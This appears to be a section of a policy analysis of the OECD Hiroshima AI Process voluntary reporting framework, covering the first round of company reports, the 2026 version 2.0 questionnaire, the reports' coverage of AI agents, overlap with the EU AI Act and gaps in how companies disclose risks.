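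The United Arab Emirates is the most awkward case. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was one of the largest open models in the world. The institute was far more clearly a developer of advanced AI than most of the 25 organisations that reported, but it could not take part, even though its government supported the process. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to the whole Friends Group, and suggest a simpler version for organisations that would struggle with the full one.

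### What the reports were good for

Three groups of researchers studied this first round. The OECD's own paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, describes the practices in the first 20 reports. Ema and colleagues, who work at Japanese universities, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025, usually the people who had written the answers. They also held a meeting with companies and officials in Tokyo that June. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 responses to a survey that also went to people who had never heard of the framework. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its donors and that one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

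The best-supported benefit is internal. Many of the people Ema and colleagues spoke to said that collecting answers had made departments talk to each other and had shown who was responsible for what. Participants told the OECD the same. This is plausible, and the benefit would be worth having even if nobody read the reports. But the evidence comes from people assessing their own work, at companies that had volunteered for it. All 11 companies in the Tokyo interviews were large, and none of the five small or medium-sized organisations in the first group took part. Several of the Japanese companies also said that coordinating between departments had been hard, so the OECD's estimate of three or four hours looks optimistic.

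The reports contained some information about risk management. The OECD found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards, and that larger technology firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to put the information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, which is the easier part of Action 7, but the OECD (2025) reported that watermarking and similar techniques remained limited beyond some large firms.

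Much of the information in the reports was already public. Some interviewees in the Tokyo study said they had mostly rearranged existing material, and a third of the reports that Bogen and colleagues read relied heavily on links. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny used links in place of answers. A link to a live web page is a particular problem in an annual report because the company can change the page without leaving a record of what it said the year before.

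One of the framework's main purposes was to allow comparison, but the first reports were hard to compare. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach. Interviewees in the Tokyo study had not known which approach the OECD wanted. Some of them also liked the loose definition of advanced AI because it left room for small language models and AI agents. A narrower form would have discouraged some of the smaller organisations from taking part, although the Code was not written for most of them.

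The lack of numbers is harder to defend. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and that most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The questions are partly at fault, because many ask whether an organisation does something rather than what it does. For example, a company asked whether it has a privacy policy will say yes. Fayston's report is an extreme case of the confusion between plans and practice, but its author stated plainly that the plan was not in use.

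When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the reports at the Tokyo meeting, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues came to share the worry that companies would write for the score and that candid companies would be punished with a low rank. This is a fair argument against ranking the reports, especially when the ranking compares a school with Microsoft, but not against asking every developer for the same few figures or a plain statement of which measures are in force. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with weaker practices may not want closer comparison, and that those with better practices gain little from reporting if readers cannot see the difference.

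Nobody verified the answers, and researchers disagree about whether the framework should address this. Ema and colleagues suggest leaving audits to separate schemes, and they want any evaluation of the reports to take account of each organisation's industry and cultural background. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts of a report were independently checked, who checked them and what they found. This would add little work, since it requires no new audits and a company that had no independent checks could say so in a sentence.

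## The revised reporting framework of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) said the revision would extend the framework "beyond large model developers" to the many other organisations that develop or deploy AI, especially small and medium-sized ones. Many of the first 25 reports had already come from such organisations, so the revision partly formalised what the OECD was already accepting.

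### What the OECD changed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, under the same seven headings. Respondents first tick one or more roles: model developer, application developer (a firm that builds products on top of models) or deployer. They then all fill in the same form. The OECD recommends each question to particular roles, but the recommendations overlap heavily. It recommends 22 of the 31 questions to deployers, and only one, about the sources of training data, to model developers alone.

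The questionnaire defines the three roles, foundation models and AI agents, but not "advanced AI systems". Ten questions use the phrase and the others refer to AI more generally, with no explanation of the difference. For example, the OECD asks how organisations monitor "advanced AI systems" after release, but asks how they govern AI risk in general. A firm that sells a simple chatbot still has to guess whether the monitoring question applies to it.

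In version 1, organisations mostly wrote free text or answered yes or no. Many of the new questions combine a list of practices to tick with space for a description. For example, an organisation describing how it looks for risks can tick internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming or both, and say whether a national AI safety institute took part. *Inside AI risk management* presents this format as a way to make reports easier to compare. Readers can count how many organisations claim a practice, but ticking a box takes little effort, and companies can see from the list what a good answer would look like.

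Some questions are more demanding than before for the largest developers. One of the new tick boxes covers the dangerous capabilities that version 1 left out. Organisations tick it if they add safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and the examples given are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy". The OECD also asks how an organisation decides that a severe risk is unreasonable, who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence that person needs. However, no question requires a test result. Most questions have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where a company can name a metric without giving its score.

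The copyright question lists AI training that "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data" among the safeguards an organisation can tick. This is closer to a legal defence of training on other people's work than to a way of protecting it.

The framework lets small firms leave out lifecycle stages that do not apply to them. They can also describe their security in general terms instead of working through the checklists, or tick a box to say that a supplier handles it under contract. The box is useful because a company that rents a model cannot guard the model's weights. But the form may not be quick to complete, as it has more than 40 lettered follow-up questions, and the instructions in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still gave the old estimate of three to four hours.

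### Who pledged and who reported

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch, according to the OECD (2026). Many were small French companies, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, but the OECD lists them all under the date 2 October.

| Country | Reports dated 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 9 |
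| Japan | 7 |
| United States | 6 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania, South Korea | 1 each |

The French reports are the country's first, while Italy and the United Kingdom still have none. Four more organisations, from France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, joined the list in November, bringing the total under version 2.0 to 35.

The list gives each organisation's country but not its role or size. More than half of the 31 are large companies, including the Japanese groups Hitachi, NEC and NTT. The newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. At least one organisation has fewer than ten employees, and the South Korean preparatory school reported again. The OECD paper *Inside AI risk management* introduces the reports as evidence about organisations "developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems", but that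 description fits only a handful of them.

The pledges are a poor guide to which leading developers reported:

| Company | Pledged by May 2026 | Report under version 2.0 by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Google | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No |
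| xAI | No | No |

Google's name does not appear in the text of either list, but each has a gap where it would fit. The OECD list has the same gap beside the report Google filed in April 2025. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is the only clear addition among the leading developers.

About 20 of the organisations that pledged had reported by the end of November. The pledge had no firm deadline, so the others have not broken it. The OECD has extended the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, and Mistral and Amazon may well file by then.

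Amazon's case also shows how loosely the OECD applies its own rules. The OECD kept the twelve-month limit, with delisting as the penalty, for the pilot of version 2.0, but at the launch it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by the end of November. Their reports were all still listed, although each was more than a year old.

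Companies also faced little political pressure to take part. At their June summit in Évian, the G7 leaders had lunch with technology executives, and France had invited Meta and Mistral, among others. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### What the reports contain on AI agents

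AI agents pursue a goal with some autonomy and use tools, for instance to search files, send emails or buy things. They were a minor subject when the G7 wrote the Code in 2023. In version 2.0 the OECD asks whether organisations build or use agents, how they identify the risks, and whether somebody can interrupt an agent or withdraw its permissions. It also asks whether users learn that an agent is acting on their behalf.

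The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) gives the first results. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and their activities range from a few internal research agents to features in thousands of product releases. Among those 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over the lifecycle;
- 8 describe assessing risk at the level of the whole system.

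The last of these practices matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's payment system. A whole-system assessment covers the model, its tools, the data and memory it can reach, the other software it connects to and the work it does. One firm with fewer than ten employees gave a better answer than many large companies gave to the 2025 questionnaire. It wrote that it checks which tools each system can reach and "what it could do without human action".

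All of these figures come from the organisations' own unverified descriptions. Twenty of the 26 say they look for agent risks, but the reports don't show how many do it well. The figures also depend on the form, which has a tick box for practices that identify agent risks. This probably helps explain why that figure is the highest. The form has no box for assessing the whole system, so some organisations may do this without mentioning it, and the true figure could be higher than eight.

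Even the figure of 26 is slightly uncertain. The OECD's question describes agentic systems as ones that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools", but in the accompanying note, agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that work on complex objectives over long periods. A company with a single customer-service bot that looks up orders could therefore reasonably answer either yes or no.

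### One framework or two

Four months before the launch, Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, simpler questionnaire, a "HAIP-lite", so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for the main framework. They reasoned that small firms have few staff to spare and often cannot see what happens further up the supply chain. An application developer, for example, may not know how its supplier selected the training data. A single form easy enough for that firm might be too easy for OpenAI.

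The OECD chose a single framework. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued that having many kinds of organisation share their practices would help AI spread across sectors and firms of all sizes. The OECD also wants reports to be comparable and consistent with other risk management systems, which is easier with one set of questions. The findings on agents also support a single framework, because the organisation that deploys an agent often decides which tools and accounts it can use. A framework limited to model developers would miss many of the decisions that make agents safe or dangerous.

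Bogen and colleagues also recommended guidance for each role and a mixture of structured and open questions, and the OECD introduced both. The OECD and Bogen and colleagues still disagree about whether large developers should have their own form.

The reports so far give some support to the OECD. More organisations have taken part, most of the leading developers that reported in 2025 have done so again, and at least one very small firm gave a useful answer. But France's G7 presidency may explain the extra French reports better than the new form does. A higher number of reports also doesn't resolve the concern about expectations, which depends on how much the large developers disclose. On paper, the OECD now asks these developers for more than it did in 2025, but it also lets them use most of the allowances it made for small firms. A frontier laboratory, like a ten-person consultancy, may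 tick "Not applicable" or describe its testing security in general terms.

The OECD could probably fix this without a second questionnaire. It already knows each respondent's role, so it could keep one form and remove some of the opt-outs for model developers. It could also let readers sort the published reports by role and size, as Bogen and colleagues recommended. Readers can currently search by keyword, country and reporting period, which does not help them compare model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic while excluding respondents such as the metro.

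### Overlap with the EU's rules

The OECD also promotes version 2.0 as a way to connect different sets of rules. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Bridging frameworks* (OECD, 2026), by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions relate to EU requirements. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the requirements, which is about 46% of the whole questionnaire.

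Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company that complies with the EU rules can reuse much of its evidence for a Hiroshima report. This seems right, and such reuse lowers the cost of reporting for companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. It also benefits the public, because much of the technical documentation under the AI Act goes to regulators, while anybody can read the Hiroshima reports on the OECD's website.

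The comparison does not show that a company that files a report complies with EU law. CeSIA measured how much of the questionnaire has a counterpart in the EU rules, not how much of the EU rules the questionnaire covers. A form with a single question about cybersecurity could score 100% on this measure. A question can also closely match a legal duty while the company's answer is vague or wrong. The EU can enforce its rules, whereas the OECD can at most take a company off a list. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Many of the 31 organisations also have little use for the overlap with the code of practice, since that code is for providers of general-purpose models.

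### Risks and the measures against them

Researchers at MIT made a more basic criticism in the autumn. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies had published about AI. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination, but only 15% mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed.

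Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified, although they did not set out to evaluate the Hiroshima reports. They recommend that companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one, so that outsiders can judge whether the most important risks are under control.

Version 2.0 does not require companies to say which risks their safety measures address. The OECD asks how an organisation classifies risks, but a company can simply tick a box saying that it has an internal taxonomy, without publishing it. Companies can also choose whether to give examples of situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable risk. The OECD asks about measures against risk separately, by stage of the lifecycle from design to monitoring. A company could therefore describe its red-teaming, access controls and review board at length without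 saying whether any of them was meant to stop the model from helping someone build a weapon.

A detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker or a plaintiff, so companies have some reason to be careful. But naming a risk and the main measure against it reveals very little, and several developers already do so in their own safety policies. Saeri and colleagues suggest a standard set of risks for every company, plus others that depend on its sector and role. The OECD could start with a table that has one row for each of the seven risk areas that Action 1 of the Code already lists.
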